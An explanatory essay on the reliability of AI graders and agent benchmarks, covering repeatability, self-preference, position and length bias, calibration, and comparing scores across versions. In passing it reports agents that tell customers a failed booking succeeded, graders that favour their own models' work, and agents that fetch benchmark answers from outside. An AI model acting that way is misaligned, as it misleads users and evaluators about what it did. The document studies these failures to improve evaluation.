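
A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict.

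An AI grader's verdicts can vary between repeated trials, even at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably occur because small rounding differences on OpenAI's servers can change which word is most likely.

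Stronger models also differ in repeatability. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each marked the same 15 answers from a Thai law exam three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's repeated marks was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Between the three models it was 0.76 to 0.82, so switching models changed the marks more than rerunning the same one.

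To make grading repeatable, a benchmark's makers have to fix and publish the grader's exact model version, full prompt, temperature and reasoning effort, the order in which it receives the work, and any tools it can use. They can reduce the remaining variation by grading everything several times and averaging the scores.

None of this helps if the company that hosts the grader changes or withdraws it. If an updated model passes 4 percentage points more of the same work, an agent tested after the update will score 4 points higher than an equally good one tested before it. If the company retires the model, nobody can grade a new agent in the same way. Benchmark makers can prepare by saving the agents' work and regrading it with a replacement while the old grader still runs. They can also choose a grader that anyone can download. *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents from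 researchers at Huawei and several Chinese universities, uses the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### The grader that OpenAI built for GDPval

OpenAI made an experimental grader from GPT-5 to imitate GDPval's expert comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random choices without ties would agree half the time, so the grader was 15.7 points above chance and the experts were 20.8 points above it. The grader's agreement above chance was therefore about three-quarters of the experts'.

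Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. It was lower for OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models often favour their own responses. The grader also has no internet access, can run only Python programs, lacks some fonts and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Because of these limits, OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable and does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

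A UK government team later tried to replicate a result from Patwardhan and colleagues. It ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort on the public tasks and sent the work to OpenAI's grading service, which scored it at 47.3%, with a margin of 6.2 points. OpenAI's official score was 34.6%, counting ties.

The grader may not account for the whole 12.7-point difference. The UK team gave GPT-5 different tools from OpenAI's and had to leave out or replace a few software packages. The service also graded 219 tasks, so at least 11 of them must be tasks that OpenAI calls ungradable, though 11 tasks can shift the score by only about 5 points. Isolating the grader's effect would require giving it the same files that the experts judged.

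### How 95% agreement can produce a false winner

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose experts consider two agents equal, with each beating a human professional in half of its comparisons.

| Who grades | Agreement with the experts | Agent A's win rate | Agent B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
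| Experts | – | 50% | 50% |
| AI grader with random errors | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| AI grader that favours A | 95% | 55% | 45% |

The grader in the last row gets only one verdict in 20 wrong for each agent. It turns some of A's losses into wins and some of B's wins into losses, which gives A a 10-point lead even though the agents are equal. The grader with random errors is wrong six times as often, but its errors cancel out.

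Random errors shrink real differences. If A truly won 60% of its comparisons and B 40%, the grader with random errors would report 54% and 46%. The order would still be right, and more tasks would make it clearer. More tasks wouldn't remove a false lead caused by systematic errors.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that a grader's accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide its peculiarities. Reporting the errors separately for each agent and in each direction is more informative.

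### One grader against the lawyers, five against each other

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat the lawyers' grading for JudgmentBench. For each of the 30 legal tasks, they compared the model's ordering of the three quality levels with the lawyers' pooled ordering. The average rank correlation was 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with comparisons. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.242 with rubrics and 0.611 with comparisons.

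The figure for rubrics is hard to interpret because the lawyers' own rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the intended order, and a grader can hardly match an ordering that is mostly noise. The lawyers' comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908, so a grader that always found that order would have had the same correlation with the lawyers. GPT-5.4's correlation with the lawyers' comparisons was only 0.375.

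Yet GPT-5.4 seemed no worse than a single lawyer. In a preliminary check with a different prompt, it preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good answer to the intermediate one 67 times. Individual lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. One possible explanation is that different lawyers make different mistakes, which cancel out when researchers pool their choices, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake throughout a task.

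GPT-5.4 also applied the rubrics differently from the lawyers. It gave better answers more points, then took those points away through deductions for faults. Removing the deductions brought its scores much closer to the intended order, but didn't do the same for the lawyers' scores. GPT-5.4-mini's closer match to the lawyers could be luck, since there were only 30 tasks, but it is a reason to test a grader before assuming the stronger model is better.

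*OmniaBench* reports more favourable results. Five models graded the same 1,102 agent runs using the same rubrics, with 9,808 criteria in total. All five gave the same verdict on 86.3% of the criteria, four agreed against one on 9.3%, and they split three to two on 4.4%. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.573. These figures imply that the graders passed about 92% of the criteria, so they would often have agreed by chance.

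Any two graders disagreed on about 6% of the criteria. Even a rate this low matters, because a run must meet every criterion to succeed, and there were about nine per run. If the disagreements were independent, two graders would agree on all nine only 55% of the time. Many disagreements wouldn't change the result, since a run that clearly fails another criterion fails anyway. But the test measured agreement on individual criteria and total points, while the leaderboard reports the share of runs that meet every criterion.

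The two results are compatible, because *OmniaBench* compared graders with one another on specific criteria, and Yang and colleagues compared a grader with lawyers on overall quality. *OmniaBench* notes that agreement between graders neither shows that their verdicts are correct nor rules out a bias they all share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes.

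Suppose five graders are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 6% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, they will agree perfectly and the vote will still be wrong 20% of the time. LH-Bench's three graders agreed moderately well with one another but hardly at all with the human expert.

### Own work, position and length

Several biases are common among AI graders, though their size varies by model. One is a preference for the grader's own work. Some of this apparent preference arises because a grader that can't solve a problem may not see why its own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using answers from similarly capable models as a baseline. On maths problems, the measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average, although for one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, it fell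 only from 54.1% to 20.0%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further evidence that graders favour models from their own family, even when grading with rubrics.

A grader may also favour whichever answer comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this effect can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. This position bias seems smaller in some recent models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found an average position bias of 0.020 in three Anthropic models. The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order reduced three graders' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading pairs.

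Length affects graders in different ways. In *Judging the Judges*, three of the five graders tended to prefer answers padded with filler, Claude tended to prefer the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short. A single correction for length would therefore improve some graders and make others worse. *Reliability without Validity* found effects of length about ten times smaller than those in studies from around 2023, but only with one kind of rubric. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found biases towards position, length and the grader's own work in graders that also handle images.

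AI graders can make further errors when they judge agents. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes graders that prefer the run with more steps, even if the extra steps achieve nothing, or that overlook a call to a nonexistent tool.

### When a failed run sounds successful

Customer-service benchmarks test fidelity well because a program can check whether an agent really changed the booking. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, gave an AI grader the records of 62 τ-bench runs. The agent had succeeded in 10 and failed in 52.

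With a general-purpose rubric, the grader passed 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. This gave a success rate of 17.7%, close to the true 16.1%, although nine of the 11 passes were wrong. In one of the wrongly passed runs, the booking system had returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked.

Quinn and colleagues then had a model revise the rubric using other runs whose outcomes it knew. The new rubric passed 6 of the 52 failures, down from 9, and as many successes as before. This cut false passes by a third, or three runs, although they describe it as roughly half. The overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The agent and the grader were also the same small model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current graders would do.

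*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a larger study, provides stronger evidence. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, and in 616 of those failures the agent told the customer that the job was done. Advani asked five AI graders to distinguish such false claims from real successes. Given one of each, the best grader would have picked out the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

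The graders tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of success, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple program that counted words and short phrases reached about 83% accuracy, but it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, and its accuracy fell below 70% when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. The graders date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

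The information given to a grader can matter as much as the choice of model. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the final reply unchanged, so a grader given only the request and the reply could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the same share of the correct runs. Without the correct runs for comparison, those figures would have looked like partial success. When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

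Advani also asked graders to go through each run turn by turn, with little benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that the faults in Mohammadi's study each changed one step of an otherwise correct run, whereas real agents can fail in less obvious ways.

### Grading without an answer key

No program could check most of the work in K-Bench. Brueckner and colleagues took 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant and ran nine models on each. Three graders, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5, marked the results from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. A mark of 8 meant a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

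The graders ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 out of 1. Their average marks differed more, with 5.37 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.24 from Grok and 6.38 from Qwen. The gap between graders was largest on scientific accuracy, the quality that takes the most expertise to judge, where it averaged 1.47 points. It was smallest on communication, where it averaged 0.59.

They also disagreed about which model was best.

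| Grader | Mark for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mark for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came first on average only because of the marks it gave as a grader. To measure its self-preference, Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher it marked its own work than other models' work, then subtracted the same difference in the other graders' marks. Its self-preference was 0.83 points, about twice its lead of 0.42. Grok, which was also a grader and a contestant, had a self-preference of 0.11. Brueckner and colleagues consider the top of the ranking unresolved.

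No model reached 8 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the grader, while two did with each of the other graders. No human graded any of the runs, so nobody knows which grader's 8 is closest to what a scientist would accept. The ranking below first place is fairly repeatable, but how closely it matches expert judgement is also unknown.

### Panels, calibration and automatic checks

Using graders from several companies should dilute any one model's bias, but K-Bench shows that three may not be enough. Ignoring only the marks each model gave itself would have increased GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from 0.42 to 0.49 points, because its low marks for Claude would still have counted. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol from the panel would have put Claude ahead by about 0.1 points. Benchmark makers should therefore exclude the models being tested from the panel, and preferably closely related models too.

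Majority voting has a similar weakness. In 335 runs, two of K-Bench's graders rated the work fully successful and one didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol was the dissenting grader in 311 of those runs, so the vote mostly reflected the ratings of the two more lenient graders.

A panel can't reveal an error that all its members share, so human experts need to grade a sample as well. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that benchmark makers should use a grader's measured rate of missed faults to correct the reported score. Suppose the experts' sample shows that the grader passes a share *s* of good work and a share *f* of bad work. If *p* is the true share of good work, the grader will report a pass rate of

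*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *s* is 0.9, *f* is 0.2 and the grader passes 55% of an agent's work, the true share of good work is 50%. If another agent writes more confidently, the grader may pass 30% of its bad work instead of 20%, and the same 55% pass rate would then mean a true share of about 42%. Experts therefore need to grade a sample of each agent's work, and grade a new sample when the agent or the grader changes. For Quinn and colleagues' grader with the general-purpose rubric, *s* was 0.20 and *f* was 0.17. The formula would then divide by only 0.03, and no correction could make the score useful.

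Calibration may also save less expert time than hoped. With no ties and as many wins as losses, 66% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Even if the AI grader marked an unlimited amount of work, the benchmark would need only about 10% (0.32²) fewer expert verdicts for the same margin of error. At 90% agreement it would need 64% fewer, but a grader can reach that level only where experts rarely disagree with each other.

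When a program can decide whether a criterion is met, an automatic check is usually better than an AI grader. A program that looks up a booking in the database isn't influenced by how confident the agent sounds. Comparing its results with an AI grader's can also show how often the grader passes failed work. But many tasks can't be graded by programs alone. In *OmniaBench*'s main set, programs alone decide only 30 of the 644 tasks.

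For the calendar repair, programs could decide every criterion except the two about the report. The maintainer could check a sample of the AI grader's verdicts on whether the report names the cause. A few people who don't write software could check its verdicts on whether they can follow the report.

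## Can scores be compared across versions, benchmarks and years?

Even with a well-checked grader, this year's score may not be comparable with last year's, because benchmark makers keep changing their tests. In June 2026 the best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks was 34.3%. In October the best score was 45.5%, but by then Cognition had released FrontierCode 2.0, with new tasks and stricter criteria. The two numbers alone don't show how much agents improved.

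Cognition also published the scores of eight models on both version 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost | Share of old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 55% |
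| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 44% |

Scores on version 1.1 can't be converted to version 2.0 scores by subtracting a fixed number of points or multiplying by a fixed factor. The models lost between 9.1 and 26.5 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its score while Kimi K3 kept only 40%. The ranking also changed, with SWE-2, Cognition's own model, falling from third of the eight to sixth.

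### Why the scores fell

Stricter criteria are only one possible cause of a change in scores between versions of FrontierCode. Cognition reports 43% more blocking criteria than in the original FrontierCode, and more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness, such as expecting an agent that is told about a bug in one part of a program to fix the same bug in a similar part. But Cognition also used 55% more projects, added security and performance work, and chose larger tasks. The official solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

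A rough calculation suggests that the number of blockers isn't the whole explanation. Suppose a task used to have seven blockers and now has ten, all equally hard and independent of one another. An agent that satisfies each blocker 92% of the time would satisfy them all in 56% of attempts before the change and 43% after it. An agent that satisfies each one 90% of the time would go from 48% to 35%. Both would lose 12 or 13 points, but Kimi K3 lost almost three times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5. So either the new blockers are harder than the old ones or the jobs have become harder.

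Cognition could separate these causes by asking maintainers to add the new kinds of criteria to some of the old tasks, then regrading patches that agents have already written for those tasks. Any fall in the scores would come from the criteria.

### How examinations link two versions

Examination boards face the same problem whenever they write a new exam. They can put the marks from two exams on one scale by having some people take both, or by using some of the same questions in both.

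The eight models are shared test-takers. If we leave out SWE-2, a straight line fits the other seven well:

new score = 2.61 × old score − 96.8.

This formula comes within 1.6 points of all seven new scores. For SWE-2, it predicts 33.7%, almost ten points more than the model achieved. Linking through shared test-takers assumes that scores on the two versions are related in the same way for every test-taker, and SWE-2 is an exception.

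That makes the formula risky for a model with only an old score. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives Anthropic's Fable 5.1 50.9% on version 1.1, which the formula converts to 36% on version 2.0. If Fable 5.1 resembled SWE-2, its version 2.0 score would be nearer 26%. The formula also fails for weak models, since it turns any old score below 37% into a negative number.

SWE-2 also fell behind on a benchmark that uses only automatic tests, which suggests that the new criteria penalising its style is not the only reason for its decline. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Cognition reports that SWE-2 came first of seven models with 92.8%. On the harder version 4 it came fourth with 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. SWE-2 may be better at the easier kind of task. Its score on FrontierCode 1.1 was also nearly 4 points higher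 than we would expect from its later score, and with only 100 tasks, chance could account for much of that difference.

Shared tasks give another way to compare scores across versions. Suppose a benchmark of calendar repairs keeps 30 tasks from last year and replaces the rest. Last year's agents averaged 60% on the shared tasks and 55% on the replaced ones. This year's agents average 70% on the shared tasks and 50% on the new ones. They are 10 points better on the shared tasks, so they would probably have scored about 65% on the replaced tasks. The new tasks are therefore about 15 points harder than the ones they replaced.

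This method assumes that the shared tasks are as hard for this year's agents as for last year's. If the tasks have leaked into training data, the agents may reproduce memorized answers. Suppose memorization accounts for 6 points of the 10-point gain on the shared tasks. Then the agents have improved by only 4 points, and the new tasks are about 9 points harder rather than 15.

The method also assumes that the grading of the shared tasks hasn't changed. If it has, the benchmark's makers can regrade old work. Terminal-Bench 4.1 kept the 66 tasks of version 4.0 but corrected some of the programs that check them, including ones that had rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, ran the corrected checks on the work it had saved from each earlier attempt, so agents didn't have to repeat the tasks (*Coding Agent Index Methodology*).

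Regrading shows how a stricter standard changes the scores of the regraded work, but it doesn't give a general way to convert old scores to new ones. Suppose two agents each scored 60% under a rubric that required only repairing the crash in the calendar's monthly view. One of them usually repairs the weekly view too, and the other never does. A new rubric that requires both repairs will give them different scores, but any formula that uses only the old score must give them the same one.

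### A win rate depends on the opponent

Win rates are even harder to compare, because they depend on the quality of the work the agent is compared with. An agent might beat a new graduate's reports 70% of the time and a senior partner's only 30%. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval came from comparisons with the work of experienced professionals. If OpenAI had hired less experienced people, the same Claude documents would probably have won more often.

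GDPval-AA uses the same public tasks with different opponents and different judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1.

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 public tasks | The same 220 |
| Opponent | A human professional | Another AI model |
| Judge | People from the occupation | One of three AI graders |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 1 |
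| Result | Share of comparisons won or tied | A rating on the Elo scale |

The three graders are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. For each comparison, the software normally picks one grader and gives it the task and both models' files, without the models' names. Tasks with sound or video always go to Gemini. After a first round of varied pairings, the software mostly matches models with similar ratings, because close contests give more information than one-sided ones.

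Artificial Analysis uses Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes, to calculate all the ratings at once. The method matters because Elo can give inconsistent rankings, as *Ranking Unraveled*, a study of ranking methods for language models, notes. One reason is that Elo, as used in chess, traditionally updates ratings after every game, so the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. Calculating all the ratings at once avoids this dependence on order.

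In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866. The usual Elo formula converts a lead of *d* points into a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Opponent | Its rating | Estimated win rate for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1600 | 82% |

All three win rates are for the same work by Claude Opus 5.5. They apply to an ideal judge, so the graders' actual choices should be somewhat closer to even. The 95% margins for the top two models are about 25 points each way, so it isn't clear which is better.

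A rating also needs a fixed point. From June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the work of human experts at 1000, so a rating of 1300 meant the graders would prefer the model's work to an expert's about 85% of the time. In September it replaced the graders with newer models, then changed the fixed point to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and began to calculate ratings with Crowd-BT. It says the ranking stayed largely the same, but a rating from July can't be compared directly with one from November, and the current ratings no longer show how a model compares with a human expert.

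The name of the fixed point needs to specify the release as well as the model. The scale fixes an earlier release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, but a newer release, from October, has a rating of 1746. If someone rebuilt the scale and set the October release at 1600 by mistake, every model would appear 146 points worse.

Smaller differences in procedure can also prevent comparison. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of a benchmark from Harvey, the legal AI company, and warns that its results aren't directly comparable with Harvey's. For instance, it rejects a document whose file name isn't exactly right, while Harvey accepts a near match. The current version also gives zero to any task in which the agent makes a serious false claim about the documents. Harvey's studies had found that such claims often decide which of two otherwise thorough answers an expert prefers. Applying this finding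 may have made the benchmark more valid, but it also made the new scores incomparable with the old ones.

### One expert report or ten?

A score can also depend on whose work the benchmark's makers used to write the criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricAtlas* with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. Language models then looked for questions that recur within each type, such as what advantage a company has over named competitors and whether that advantage can last. This produced 921 questions, divided into 8,160 yes-or-no checks of whether a report contains the required analysis. Ten agents wrote reports on one task of each type, and an AI grader applied the checks.

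In the typical type, a single expert report covered only 54% of the questions. Wang and colleagues recalculated the agents' scores using only the questions that each task's expert report covered. They compared the new ranking with the ranking from all the questions using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.60 means that nine pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings.

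| Questions kept | Rise in average score | Kendall's τ with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the report behind the task | 10.5 points | 0.60 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 1.2 points | 0.81 |
| Random, with the same mix of common and rarer questions | 5.6 points | 0.74 |

The ranking changes partly because fewer questions are used, since a random selection also changes it. Scores rise partly because a single report contains more of the common questions, which agents answer better. The rest of the rise may be harmless, because Wang and colleagues took each task's topic from the same report, and the request may have led agents towards that report's questions. The experiment shows how much the choice of report matters, but not which set of questions is fairest.

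Combining reports reduces the problem. With one randomly chosen report for each type, the average τ was 0.69, and the leading agent changed in 24% of trials. The average τ rose to 0.79 with three reports and 0.95 with ten, and the leader never changed. A benchmark whose rubrics each reflect one maintainer's standards may have a similar weakness, though software could differ from financial research. Averaging over many tasks should make the ranking more stable, but a second maintainer would probably add criteria that the first had left out.

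Wang and colleagues also had a second AI grader assess all the reports. Its scores were 8.0 points lower on average, but it put 42 of the 45 pairs of agents in the same order. It reversed none of the pairs that the first grader had separated by more than two points. Rankings may therefore stay much the same even when a change of grader shifts the scores. But human checking did not strongly confirm either grader's verdicts. One of the researchers, a graduate student in finance, checked 300 verdicts and agreed with the two graders on 74% and 72% of them, although the sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

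### Automatic scores can mislead as well

Removing human judgement doesn't guarantee that scores can be compared. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a benchmark with an automatic scorer. An agent has to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

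The benchmark had two faults. Its harness retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the list, which left the model almost nothing to do. Its scorer checked the format of the list and the agent's own account of its work, but did not compare the records with the correct ones. A list of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct list, and an empty list scored 0.648.

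Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with each harness and each scorer. The new scorer used F1, which is 1 if the list contains all the correct records and no others, and 0 if it contains no correct records.

| | Harness does the work | Model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | All seven score 0.987 | 0.000 to 0.948 |
| Comparison with the correct records | All seven score 1.000 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

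Correcting only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the harness was still doing the task for them. Correcting only the harness separated the models, but not by the accuracy of their lists. Four models submitted perfect lists and received between 0.768 and 0.948 from the original scorer, while Llama-3.3-70B submitted no correct records and received 0.523. With the original harness, the models' submissions were byte-for-byte identical, so the tie was perfectly reproducible but gave no information about the models.

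The table covers one task with five sets of data, on a benchmark with unusually bad faults. Zhang and colleagues found no such fault in the scorer of τ-bench, which checks the final state of the customer database. But when they ran three models on it with each of its four standard harnesses, the choice of harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. Much of this could be chance, since there were so few tasks and only one attempt at each. But Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence, including *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), that agents' results vary with the harness, the prompt and random chance.

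Benchmark makers can avoid some confusion by saying exactly what they tested. In its ranking of coding agents, Artificial Analysis lists each combination of model, harness and settings separately, so each score describes the combination rather than the model alone. For FrontierCode 1.1, Epoch AI notes that different models ran in different harnesses, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and includes each model's harness in its data. A buyer who plans to use another harness should expect a different result.

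### What a reader needs to check a score

To check a score that includes judgement, outsiders need the benchmark's makers to publish which version of the criteria produced it and when they finalised that version. Wang and colleagues settled their weights before they looked at the agents' results, so they couldn't choose weights that favoured a particular agent. When the scoring changes, the makers should regrade every model. Artificial Analysis did this in November 2026, after the makers of the physics benchmark CritPt improved its grading.

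Each judge's verdicts should be available separately. Brueckner and colleagues reported each grader's marks for K-Bench, and without them readers could not have seen that Claude would have won if GPT-5.6 Sol had not been on the panel. Wang and colleagues plan to release every verdict with their scoring code, which will let anyone recalculate the scores under different rules without paying for new grading.

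A human baseline helps to show how strict the criteria are. Suppose an agent scores 40% on last year's calendar benchmark and 30% on this year's, while experienced contributors working under the same conditions score 80% and 60%. The agent's score is half the contributors' score in both years, so its drop probably reflects a harder test. This comparison works only if the contributors are equally skilled in both years, and recruiting them each year costs money. In METR's study, maintainers also rejected many patches written by humans, which shows why the baseline is worth having.

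Benchmark makers should also report the automatic and judged parts separately. Suppose agents pass all the calendar benchmark's automatic checks in 60% of attempts in both years, while the share that also satisfies the maintainers falls from 45% to 30%. A single score would suggest that agents had become worse at programming. The separate figures show that their code passes the automatic checks as often as before, so either its style has become worse or the maintainers have become stricter. Anyone who distrusts the maintainers' judgement can still use the pass rate on the automatic checks.

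Wang and colleagues' two AI graders agreed fairly well on whether a report contained a required analysis, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed much less on whether the report's arguments had particular flaws, such as overstated claims about causes, where the typical kappa was 0.16. Wang and colleagues left the flaws out of the score because including them would have made the total depend much more on the choice of grader.

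Finally, benchmark makers can publish the ranking under several sets of weights. In *RubricAtlas*, a question that appears in only a minority of expert reports counts twice as much as a common one. Claude Opus 5.5 came first under these weights, and also when both kinds of question counted equally or the common ones counted double. GLM-5.3 came first only when Wang and colleagues dropped the rarer questions. A reader who wants only the standard analysis might therefore prefer GLM-5.3. Under the main weights, Claude Opus 5.5 led GLM-5.3 by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the winner is uncertain even if the weights stay the same.

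### Public tasks or private ones?

The easiest way to let outsiders check a benchmark is to publish its tasks, criteria and solutions, but agents can then find the answers. Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are public, and agents can use the internet while they work. Artificial Analysis therefore has another AI agent read the full record of every attempt that passes, and gives zero to any that obtained the answer from outside. This can catch an agent that downloads a solution, but it is less likely to catch one that learned the solution during training, because the record may show only correct work.

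FrontierCode's tasks are private, which makes this kind of training harder but not impossible. The tasks come from open-source projects, so the change that each project merged is often online. Copying that change may not earn much credit, however, since Cognition says the official solution differs from it in 80% of version 2.0's tasks. To test a commercial model, testers also have to send it the tasks, usually on its developer's servers, and trust the developer not to train on them.

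Because the criteria are secret, readers can't inspect them. They know that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, but not how much it lost because its code didn't work and how much because a maintainer disliked the way it was written. Other maintainers of the same projects also can't say whether they would have rejected the same patches. Secrecy mainly hides mistakes in the tests when a benchmark relies only on automatic checks, but when it includes expert preferences, readers also can't tell whose preferences they are.

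Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs FrontierCode 2.0's 132 unreleased tasks with the same tests and rubrics, using GPT-6 Luna as the AI grader. This can show whether the ranking stays the same in a new set of runs, but not whether the rubrics are fair. To check fairness, Cognition could let other maintainers review a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often those maintainers disagreed with the verdicts.

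Benchmark makers can also publish only part of a test. Harvey has released some example tasks and keeps 120 private ones for scoring, according to Artificial Analysis. The examples show readers what the criteria look like, but readers have to trust that the private tasks are similar. A larger public sample would also make it possible to check whether agents have trained on the public tasks. They probably have if the public and private tasks were equally hard when the benchmark came out and agents later do much better on the public ones.

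Some benchmarks can generate new tasks as needed. ComtradeBench creates its trade records from a number called a seed, which also determines the correct answer. Its makers can publish the whole program and still test agents on unused seeds, although an agent could learn the general pattern. This wouldn't work for a maintainer's preferences, because no program can generate her opinion of a new patch.

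Publishing old versions may be the best compromise for those benchmarks. Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0, so releasing the tasks and rubrics of version 1.1 would do little harm to current scores. Other maintainers could then check how many of the old blockers were faults and how many were matters of taste. Cognition would have to withhold any tasks it wanted to reuse as a link to later versions.
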